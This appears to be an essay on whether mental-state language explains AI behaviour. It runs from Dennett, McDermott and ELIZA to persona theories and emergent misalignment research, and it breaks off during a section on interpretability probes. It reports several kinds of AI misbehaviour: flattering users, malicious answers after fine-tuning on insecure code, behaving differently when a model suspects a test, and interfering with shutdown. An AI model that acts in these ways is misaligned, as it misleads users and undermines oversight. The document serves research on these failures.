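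We can learn more about how someone calculates from their mistakes than from their correct answers. When working out seven times five, someone who adds up sevens and loses count will probably say 28 or 42, but someone who carelessly halves seventy has no particular reason to give either number. Similarly, a researcher studying how a language model does arithmetic learns little from its correct answer to seven times five, and more from the particular errors it makes in long multiplications.

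Skinner wanted to replace explanations based on beliefs and desires with laws that connect stimuli with responses. Dennett objected with the example of a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. If it had learned only those movements, and someone moved the bar an inch further away, it would take four steps and jab its nose into empty air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants food and can see the bar will expect it to take a fifth step. Dennett thought Skinner's laws seemed to work only because Skinner's experimental boxes left the animals one sensible thing to do.

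He therefore advised researchers to assume intelligence provisionally in their explanations, then find the mechanism that produces it. On this view mental terms are useful placeholders, which is the best reply to the charge of circularity. Even "sleep-inducing power" can be a placeholder if a chemist treats it as the name of an unknown ingredient and looks for that ingredient. Chemists eventually isolated one such ingredient, morphine, from opium.

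Dennett cited AI research as a case where the loan had been repaid, but people wrote AI programs by hand at the time. A programmer who wants a computer to "consider the right information" has to turn that phrase into instructions before the program will run, so a working program shows that somebody has repaid the loan by spelling out the steps. Training removes this guarantee, so a company can sell a network that answers questions helpfully even though nobody has explained how it does so.

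### Borrowed words

Placeholders can mislead people who forget that they are placeholders. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott accused his colleagues of fooling themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott wrote that, until proven innocent, this researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, especially himself. He should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it performs part of understanding. McDermott called names like "UNDERSTAND" wishful mnemonics.

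Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* discusses a program that represents happiness as a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. Replacing every label with a meaningless one gives something like G1071(G1072, G1073), which could just as well be about hamburgers. The essay suggests scrambling all the names in a program and seeing whether somebody else can work out what they refer to. Some names would pass this test. If a chess program counts White's pieces and pawns under a meaningless name, a reader can still work out what the name means, because the number starts at sixteen and drops by one whenever Black captures something.

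Renaming a part takes away the support its old name gave to claims about its abilities, so the builder has to offer evidence for them. It doesn't show that the part lacks those abilities. McDermott made the same complaint about the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles. In a remark quoted in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, he proposed calling it the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". The program would have solved the same puzzles under that name, but fewer people would have expected it to solve problems of every kind.

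Nobody names the individual weights of a trained network, so words borrowed from psychology now appear mostly in descriptions of what the network does. Mitchell cites David Silver, who led the work on Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and said that in one game it did not think it would win until near the end. We can easily restate this literally, because AlphaGo calculated an estimate of its chances, and Silver presumably meant that the estimate became favourable late in the game. Mitchell also cites IBM's statement that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages", which has no such obvious literal replacement.

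Mitchell accepts that scientists may intend such phrases as shorthand, but she thinks they mislead the public and can unconsciously affect how experts think. She finds the same problem in the names of tests. After programs beat human scores on datasets named after skills such as reading comprehension, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The datasets tested only limited versions of those skills, and many let programs score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

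Researchers disagree about what to call the text that many language models write before answering, usually known as a chain of thought. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling it reasoning or thinking and prefer "intermediate tokens". They discuss how DeepSeek's R1 model wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem and impressed its developers, as if it had suddenly realised something. In a person, "aha" may mark a sudden internal change, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model has no such internal state, and that its next step differs from the last only because its context now contains one more token.

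This is a good reason not to treat the word "aha" as evidence of a realisation. It doesn't rule one out, because the calculation that produced the word may have included some representation of an earlier mistake. Researchers would have to examine the network to find out. The objection is more convincing when applied to what people infer from calling the text "thinking". Under that name, a longer text looks like more effort, and some researchers have used length as a measure of effort or difficulty. People are less likely to draw that inference from "more intermediate tokens".

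Researchers can also use mental words more carefully. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) agrees that loose talk of AlphaGo "discovering" a move hides how little anyone has explained. He proposes listing what a word such as "intention" leads us to expect, then testing systems for it. Someone who intends to walk to the bakery normally sticks to her decision, doesn't plan to buy more than she can carry, and looks for another route if the street is closed. We also expect some skill. If a beginner hits the bullseye with his first dart and misses with the next two, we call the first throw lucky even though he was aiming for it.

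"The robot intends to fetch the coffee" can then be split into several claims, some of which may be true and others false. McDermott's test does not undermine these claims, because we can check whether a robot looks for another route when its way is blocked, whatever its programmers call the part responsible.

### What the listener adds

Users also apply psychological terms to machines. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that holds typed conversations by searching for keywords and applying templates. Given the sentence "It seems that you hate me", it can find "you" and "me", take the words between them, and insert them into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

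Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without losing the patient's confidence. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker, as do the background knowledge and insight that the speaker attributes to the other party.

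Weizenbaum expected people to lose their wonder at a program like ELIZA once they understood how it worked, and to think they could have written it themselves. But his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, typed in a few sentences and asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that short exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is warranted became known as the ELIZA effect.

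The story of the secretary is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Berry and Ciston (2024) searched the archives for the women in Weizenbaum's accounts. They found signs that someone had tidied up his best-known ELIZA conversation before publication, and wondered whether the "young lady" in it was a composite of several users. They are satisfied that the secretary used the program. But her request for privacy doesn't show that she thought it understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

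Dennett answered the charge of anthropomorphism by arguing that ascribing beliefs and goals can be "conceptually innocent". He imagined predicting the behaviour of creatures on a distant planet. We could do this using only the ideas of rationality, perception and action, without supposing that the creatures share our attitudes, pleasures or weaknesses. This justifies a chess player in expecting a program to take an undefended knight, but it doesn't cover much of what people say about AI assistants. Someone who calls a model eager to please, or says that it felt embarrassed by a mistake, is attributing to it human inclinations that Dennett left out.

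His method also gives the right result for ELIZA, because anyone who treats it as a rational listener will soon make false predictions. If a user types "It seems that you refrigerator me", a rational listener would ask what she means, but ELIZA's template can produce "What makes you think I refrigerator you".

### Intelligence and the observer

In a 1948 report quoted in Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Turing wrote that whether a machine seems intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the machine's properties. We are hardly tempted to imagine intelligence in something if we can explain and predict what it does, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. One person may therefore find a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not.

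Turing proposed a small chess experiment. A mathematician works out a machine's moves with pencil and paper by following its rules. In another room, a rather poor player plays either against these moves or against another poor player, without knowing which. Turing, who had tried something similar, thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell. The mathematician sees the same moves but knows that they come from rules.

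A designer who has lost track of her patches, like the programmer in Minsky's account, may start to call her program clever or stubborn. If Turing was right, she may mainly be showing that she can no longer predict the program from its rules. In that case, her description would not explain the program.

Turing said that we see no intelligence where we see no plan, so unpredictability alone doesn't make a machine seem intelligent. A roulette wheel is unpredictable, but nobody thinks it is clever. The observer also has to notice some order in the behaviour that she can't yet derive from rules, and that order is a property of the machine.

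Proudfoot draws a stronger conclusion from the same passage. She argues that for Turing, people's responses partly determine whether a machine is intelligent, so there is no observer-independent fact to collect evidence about. The passage supports this less well than she suggests, because Turing gave the machine's properties as much weight as the observer's state of mind, and he was writing about what we regard as intelligent, which may differ from what is intelligent.

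A mechanical explanation discredits a mental description only if the mechanism fails to do what we would expect from the description. ELIZA's templates don't do what understanding does, so it was wrong to describe the program as an understanding listener. But if researchers found out exactly how a program compares future moves and chooses among them, they would have explained how it plans, just as learning how the heart works explains how it pumps blood.

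### One answer, three explanations

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, which is false, and an AI assistant agrees. The assistant may believe the claim, or it may know the claim is false but want to please the user. Or it may only be continuing text, and in the texts it learned from, people tend to go along with what someone has just said. All three explanations fit the reply, so the user has to vary the prompt to find out more.

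She could ask whether the wall is visible and give no opinion of her own. She could claim that it isn't visible. Or she could make the original claim at the end of a long conversation in which the assistant has agreed with everything, but add that she would welcome any correction.

| Change of prompt | If it believes the claim | If it knows better but wants to please | If it continues text in which people agree |
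|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Says the wall is visible | Says it is not | Gives whichever answer usually follows the question |
| User says the wall is not visible | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| False claim after many agreements, with a request for corrections | Agrees | Corrects her | Agrees |

The predictions differ enough for a patient user to make progress in telling the explanations apart, but each depends on further assumptions. The first explanation predicts these results only if the assistant also wants to say what it believes. The second assumes that the assistant takes her request for corrections at face value. An assistant that wants to please might suspect that she would still rather be right, and agree again. A defender of the second explanation could therefore explain away a failed prediction by changing what the assistant supposedly believes about her. Both explanations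 can also be true, since an assistant might have the facts wrong and want to please.

The third explanation is the hardest to test. A request for corrections is also text, and written requests for corrections are often followed by corrections, so the last entry in that column could just as easily be "corrects her". Everything a language model writes is a continuation of text. Unless someone specifies which texts the model is following and how, "it continues text" explains no more than "it wants to please", although it sounds more mechanical. Both may even be true, since a network could produce its continuation partly by calculating what would please the reader.

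It still matters which explanation is closest to the truth, because each suggests a different repair. If the assistant has the facts wrong, its developers might add better information about the wall to its training. If it knows the facts but still answers wrongly, they should look at how they rewarded its answers. If they found that the people who scored those answers gave higher marks for agreement, they would know what to change, and they would have begun to explain the behavior without assuming the intelligence implied by "wants to please".

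### Who has the belief?

All three explanations use the word "it", but with a language model it isn't clear what the word refers to, because the same weights can serve many conversations at once and produce a different character in each.

In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, the character can have beliefs or tell lies, while the network produces what such a character would be likely to say. They illustrated this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. In the story of the game, the character had an object in mind from the start, but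 nothing in the network needs to correspond to this.

Describing a network as playing a role lets people apply ordinary mental words to the character instead of the network. But the description is borrowed from human acting, where an actor usually knows that he is acting and has some reason to take the part. We can't assume either is true of a network, so the description doesn't explain why the network produces one character and not another.

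More recent answers give the chatbot a more definite identity. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He says it has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which need not be beliefs and desires in the full sense. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the other candidates Chalmers considers, including the model itself and the hardware that runs it. The hardware is a poor candidate because a company can send successive messages from one conversation to different machines, each of which also handles other people's conversations.

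Congdon considers the search for a physical location a dead end, and objects that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Predicting the model's behavior doesn't require settling that question. But calling something a "quasi-belief" doesn't supply a mechanism, so the explanation still assumes the intelligence it is supposed to explain.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds two candidates for what the mind is, based on evidence that different personas correspond to different regions of activity inside a model. In one conversation, the activity drifted from the assistant's typical region to that of another persona, called Aura. On the paper's instance-persona view, this conversation contained two minds, because a mind lasts only as long as a single persona is active. On the model-persona view, Aura's mind is the set of mechanisms in the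 model that contribute to behaviour whenever that persona is active, so every conversation that drifts to Aura involves the same mind. The paper doesn't choose between these views and the more usual one that each virtual instance has its own mind.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) uses Dennett's idea of a real pattern to argue that a character has a mind if ascribing mental states to it gives accurate, robust and manageable predictions. On this view, the underlying model is only the engine that simulates the character. The argument answers the objection that a character is too insubstantial to have a mind because several models, or different pathways through one model, may produce its replies.

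If a character's belief is a pattern in its replies, it is easier to say who has the belief but harder to use the belief to explain anything. Citing the belief shows that a new reply fits the pattern, but not what produced the reply. An interpretationist can answer that explanations by belief never did more than this, even for people. Developers who want to change the reply must still look for its causes in the model and the text of the conversation.

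Perhaps some beliefs belong to the model, and others to a single conversation or a character. If a user tells an assistant that her sister is called Anna, it can use the name for the rest of that conversation. The weights haven't changed, so without some shared memory it won't know the name in another conversation. The belief that Paris is the capital of France will probably appear in almost every conversation, so we have more reason to ascribe it to the model. The car dealer's false mileage belongs only to the character. The user could find out where the mistake about the Great Wall belongs by asking the neutral question in several new conversations, and then putting it to different characters.

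## How well developers predict the behaviour of their own models

Developers have to choose an assistant's training before they can see how it will behave in millions of conversations. This is harder than investigating a single mistake, which a user can do by asking the assistant a few more questions. Some developers now choose the training by asking what kind of character it will produce.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training its general-access models. An earlier version listed separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. For example, it tells Claude to put safety (not undermining appropriate human oversight) first when its aims conflict, and explains that current models may be mistaken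 or have flawed values. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned the reason will also apply it to cases no rule mentions, as a sensible employee would. The document justifies its use of human concepts by citing the large role of human text in Claude's training.

Anthropic's account of persona selection offers developers a way to predict the effects of training. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its operating instructions secret. It could train the assistant to claim that it doesn't know them, or to reply that it can't reveal them. Both answers would pass a test that checked only whether the secret got out, but the first is a lie, so the account predicts that training on it will make the assistant more likely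 to lie about other things.

Some experiments support this way of thinking. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and others, who added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text and got a worse-behaved assistant. Adding descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin toss. The toss would decide whether the assistant had to do a task the model tends to prefer or one it tends to avoid. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, the same model before post-training usually gave both results about equal probability. Someone who knew the assistant's preferences could have guessed the direction of this effect, but would probably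 not have expected it in the user's half of the conversation.

The theory is less useful for predicting mistakes that people rarely make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limits of the underlying network, which is like an author who lacks the skill to write a clever character well. They may be right, but then the theory predicts only what the character will attempt, and developers have to find its failures by testing.

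### Training on insecure code

The best-known surprise in this field came from a side project at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group. In late 2024 Jan Betley and colleagues there fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model that then powered most versions of ChatGPT, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and no warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers recommended dangerous remedies for boredom, chose leading Nazis as dinner guests or called for AI to enslave humans. Betley and colleagues (2025) called this emergent misalignment.

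Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned models gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The 5.9% figure is a better guide to how common the behaviour was, because the team chose the smaller set from questions that elicited it. In an interview with AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, the senior author Owain Evans said that the original GPT-4o gave essentially no such answers in thousands of attempts.

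The team also trained comparison models to find out what had caused the change:

- With the same kinds of request but secure code, the model gave at most 1 or 2% misaligned answers.
- When the user asked for insecure code, for example for a class on computer security, most of the misalignment disappeared.
- A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests rarely gave malicious answers to neutral questions, whereas the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.
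- When the training examples contained insecure code only after a certain trigger, the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

The classroom comparison is the best evidence for psychological reasoning. The assistant writes insecure code in both cases, and only the request differs. The code alone gives no reason to expect different results, but considering what kind of person would write it does. A teacher may honestly supply a faulty example, while a helpful colleague would not insert one without saying so.

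### What researchers expected

The team was studying a different question, whether models can describe behaviour they have learned, when it asked the insecure-code model to rate its own alignment with human values. Its rating was 40 out of 100. Betley wondered whether the rating was accurate and began asking the model other questions. Evans at first suspected that the fine-tuning had simply broken the model.

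Before publishing, the team asked AI researchers to judge a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment* collects reactions from people who said afterwards that they had expected the results. The survey guards against such hindsight because its respondents didn't know which results were real. But Evans told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the survey was small, and that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. The survey also measured what researchers thought before the result had made persona explanations popular.

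The persona account explains it easily in retrospect. On one version of the account, training examples work like evidence about the Assistant's character, so we can write

new odds = old odds × (probability of the example if malicious ÷ probability if helpful)

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious character is twice as likely as a benign one to write each piece of insecure code. If the examples count as independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and make them roughly even. Six thousand examples would leave almost no doubt, yet the model gave malicious answers to only 6 to 20% of the questions.

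Anthropic's researchers accept that this version is somewhat too strong. Evans suggested two reasons why the change is only partial. Once the model always writes insecure code, the training data put little pressure on it to become worse, and in one experiment several further passes through the data hardly increased the misalignment. Programming tasks also look very different from questions about dinner parties, so the old character may survive in the model's answers to such questions. Both explanations are plausible, but Evans proposed them after seeing the results, and he said the team ultimately didn't know what caused those results.

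### Predictions made in advance

A theory that explains past surprises should also help predict new ones. Evans's team tested whether a model could acquire a bad character from data that contained no bad behaviour. They collected 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a taste for Wagner, that each fit many people but together fit only Hitler. After fine-tuning on them, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, which the researchers had kept out of the data. A filter that checked each fact separately would have found nothing wrong. The result is a success for the persona idea, but Evans said the team had adjusted the setup to make it work, so we can't infer from it how often this happens by accident.

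A model can behave well on some topics and badly on others, which can mislead a developer because people usually expect a character to be much the same across topics. The team trained a model on recipes that were normal except for those with fish or seafood, which contained something poisonous. The model gave ordinary advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry. Models trained on a mix of good and bad data, or on bad data and then good data, also seemed well behaved until a prompt resembled the bad examples. A developer who questioned such a model only on ordinary topics would think the good data had fixed it.

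Developers continued to miss cases after they knew about the phenomenon. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer harmful requests, to measure what their systems could do without safeguards. Evans said that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models turned out to have somewhat malicious attitudes of their own, which the company had not intended and had not noticed while using them.

Some effects of training have no human counterpart. In another experiment from Evans's group, a model trained to like owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that might be associated with owls. A second model trained on the remaining numbers came to prefer owls about 60% of the time. The preference transferred well when both models derived from the same original model, but not when one was a GPT model and the other a Llama model. Nothing we know about people who like owls would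 lead us to expect this transfer. A developer who knows which models have a common origin can at least tell where to look for it, so the history of the system is more useful here than its psychology.

### A statistical forecast of misconduct

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict the same kind of misbehaviour without any theory of character. When a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. They recorded these lists for the fine-tuning data before the fine-tuning took place, averaged them, and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average:

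distance = 1 − cosine similarity

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that, after harmful fine-tuning, models gave worse answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Closeness was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. The rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that the order of the distances exactly reversed the order of the scores. It was only −0.07 for models without the harmful fine-tuning. The paper also reports that activity inside models before fine-tuning could predict their alignment scores afterwards.

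The figure of −0.73 overstates how easy prediction is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between single answers, and reported the layer that gave the best results. The scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60). The method also ranks prompts by how badly a model will answer them, but doesn't predict how bad the answers will be overall.

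Li and colleagues argue that their results refute the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They compared four fine-tuned models with the same models when instructed to be evil. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75 in the fine-tuned models and only −0.08 in the instructed ones. But the correlations behind the second average ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so instructed evil also depended on distance, in opposite ways in different models. The comparison is evidence against a complete change of character, but it is much weaker evidence against Evans's version, because he had already said in 2025 that misbehaviour was more frequent when prompts resembled the training data.

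Other results are harder to explain psychologically. When the researchers rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could also change the score, with an average spread of 51 to 74 points across the four models tested. Distance didn't predict these changes. A formula fitted to each model's earlier answers predicted them moderately well, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but a developer can use it only after the fine-tuned model exists.

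All these forecasts depend on how researchers count misaligned answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored identical answers with different AI judges and cut-off points and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. We can't subtract this rate from the rates for insecure code, because the models and scoring differed, but it suggests that almost any unusual fine-tuning may cause some misalignment.

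Evans also offers a psychological explanation for the bad taste in films. The worst thing a bad character can do when recommending a film is to recommend a terrible one. This may be true, but Evans needs to say what this kind of account would not explain, since it can explain both poisonous recipes and poor taste in films.

Even an apparent cure for misalignment can be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, mainly because of a difference in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, and comparing each model with its original version and with one trained on similar harmless data. That would make it easier to test whether a supposed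 persona changes all eight together.

### How people generalise from a few answers

Most people who decide where to use a model have never fine-tuned one. They guess what else it can do from what they have seen it get right and wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. Participants learned whether one question had been answered correctly and then judged whether another would be. Their guesses were consistent enough that a fairly simple language program could learn to predict them.

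The patterns fit the models of the time poorly. A person who can solve a hard physics problem can nearly always do simple arithmetic, but a language model that solved the same problem might fail at the arithmetic. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because people who had seen it succeed trusted it with questions it got wrong. Those models are now old, and the participants were not their developers, so the results are weak evidence of how well an AI company in 2026 can predict its own models.

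Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, identified one cause of such mistakes. People judge the difficulty of a task by how hard it is for humans, so when an AI fails at something easy for humans, they conclude that it is bad at nearly everything. This inference is often sensible about people, but whether it is sensible about a machine depends on whether skills that go together in humans also go together in the machine, which one can find out only by measuring them. Stich's view that we understand others by comparing them with ourselves would lead us to expect this error.

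### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists have better methods than casual guessing, and in *Machine Psychology* (2023), Hagendorff proposed using them on language models. Researchers would give models experiments designed for people and draw conclusions from how the answers change with the questions. This doesn't require understanding the network, but the results can quickly go out of date. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that as GPT-3 models got larger, they made more of the intuitive mistakes people make on trick questions, but that these mistakes largely disappeared in ChatGPT.

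Developers may not be able to predict a model's behaviour from its answers to a personality questionnaire. *The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in tasks involving, for example, risk-taking and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Post-training made the scores more stable and more like human ones, but the scores didn't reliably predict behaviour. Telling a model to adopt a certain personality changed its answers in the intended direction but had little consistent effect on its behaviour.

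Part of the trouble may be that models can detect when they are being given a personality test. Salecha and colleagues (2024) varied how many questions from a standard personality test they gave models at once. When more questions made the test easier to identify, the answers moved towards the traits people admire. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person well into the top fifth.

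The insecure-code model's poor rating of its own alignment shows that a self-description can still be informative. Evans's group also trained models to prefer gambles to safe choices, without using words such as "risk", and the models then called themselves bold and risk-seeking. In these experiments, the researchers asked about a strong, specific tendency they had just trained into the model, whereas general questionnaires cover traits that nobody has shown the model to have. Even the trained models' answers were sometimes unreliable. Some models said that a stranger called Alice shared their taste for risk, unless their training had included other people who behaved differently.

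### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI had much more evidence than questionnaires when it updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, but it still released a version that flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. The company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI soon published a longer account of how the update had passed its tests. The company had run automated evaluations of the model's personality, general usefulness and abilities such as mathematics and coding. It had tried the model on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Its experts had also talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the other results were good. No test in the approval process specifically measured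 sycophancy.

The update combined several changes. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, highlighted OpenAI's explanation that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

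A developer thinking in psychological terms could have foreseen the danger, since anyone rewarded for winning approval may learn to flatter. Researchers at Anthropic had also reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. But nobody could have worked out from the psychology of approval how strong the effect would be in combination with the other changes.

Willison took the phrase "vibe check" as further evidence that the whole industry runs on vibes. In this case the vibe check worked better than any other part of the process. The testers' impressions were vague and psychological, but they revealed a problem that the numerical tests were not designed to measure. A score for sycophancy might have been more accurate than either, but the tests did not include one.

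### Models that suspect a test

A test predicts a model's later behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it will in use. Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of both and asked which came from tests. The best models did far better than chance, though not quite as well as people.

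A model's behaviour can, but need not, depend on whether it believes it is being tested. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and others trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of label in Python programs, only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when it was told that it was being evaluated or could infer this from the prompt. Adding type hints is harmless, but training could presumably make a harmful behaviour depend on the same belief.

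A thousand tests without a failure would normally support an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate. But suppose that the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, and that it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. Only the other 40 are then evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 7%. Running more tests of the same kind helps only slowly, because the model would suspect 96% of those too.

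The figures rest on the worst-case assumption that a model's behaviour when it suspects a test tells us nothing about its behaviour when it doesn't. Developers can try to do better by making tests more realistic, or by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. They would hardly think of doing either if they regarded the test results as a random sample. They can see the problem by taking the intentional stance, since a system that wants to pass and knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well during the test. This reasoning doesn't require the model to have wants in any deep sense, but it also doesn't show how often the model will behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

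Developers can also make the opposite mistake. Gupta and colleagues discuss experiments in which models interfered with attempts to shut them down, which looked like a wish to survive. Other researchers then found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and from incentives to finish the task. A developer who assumed a survival instinct would expect resistance in many situations where clearer instructions would prevent it.

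### Forecasting capability

Statistical forecasts have their best record in predicting how well a model will perform on average. A scaling law relates a model's prediction error on text, called its loss, to the amount of computation used in training:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

C is the computation, c is the error that no amount of computation would remove, and b is a negative number. Developers train a series of small models, fit a, b and c to the results, and use the formula to predict the loss of a much larger model. If b were −0.05, for example, using 10,000 times as much computation would reduce the removable part of the error to about 63% of its original size. OpenAI (2023) reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems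 from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.

No psychological description could have produced such numbers. But the loss is an average over a lot of text, and particular abilities don't always improve smoothly as it falls. The same report mentions a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

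Forecasts based on human judgement have been less accurate. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

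The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, which is some evidence that people who know a field can better predict how capabilities will develop. The evidence is limited because a single question can't separate knowledge from optimism, and optimistic predictions do well when progress is fast. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an extraordinary pace of development.

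Developers cannot use any of this to predict how a more capable model will behave. Capability is what a model can do at its best, and it usually grows with computation and better methods, so past results are a reasonable guide to its direction. Training on 6,000 examples of code, or adding a reward for thumbs-up ratings, can change a model's conduct without much effect on a measure of general ability. The insecure-code model scored only slightly lower than before on a broad test of knowledge. Evans also found that GPT-4.1, a stronger model than GPT-4o, became misaligned much more often after the same kind of training. Developers tracking only capability would have had no warning that the stronger model's conduct was easier to spoil.

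Psychological reasoning about a model's conduct has so far been better at suggesting what might go wrong and which comparison to run, as with the classroom request and the 90 facts. Statistical methods have been better at estimating how often it goes wrong and on which prompts, if someone has chosen the right thing to measure. Developers who want to know whether a new reward will produce flattery therefore have reason to use both. They can guess from what they know of people that the model might flatter, and then, before release, count how often it agrees with a false statement.

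## What inspecting a network's internals adds

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. People can guess how training will change a model's character, or count how often it flatters users, without examining that activity. Researchers who do examine it might find out what the parts of a network do, which would give designers something like the understanding they have of a handwritten program. They might also find the mechanism behind behaviour that people describe in psychological terms, such as "it wants to please".

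*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that understanding neural networks should be much easier than understanding living things, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built. The conclusion is plausible, but the advantage comes from having access to the network rather than from having built it, since nobody chose its weights. A researcher can record every number inside a network, run the same input again, and change a single number to see what happens, which no biologist can do with a brain. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this, including people who had no part in training the network.

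### Reading and changing activity

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activity, which we can call h. A probe is a small formula that reads a property from this list. To find out whether a model's activity shows that a sentence is about France, a researcher records the activity for many sentences, labels each sentence, and fits

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

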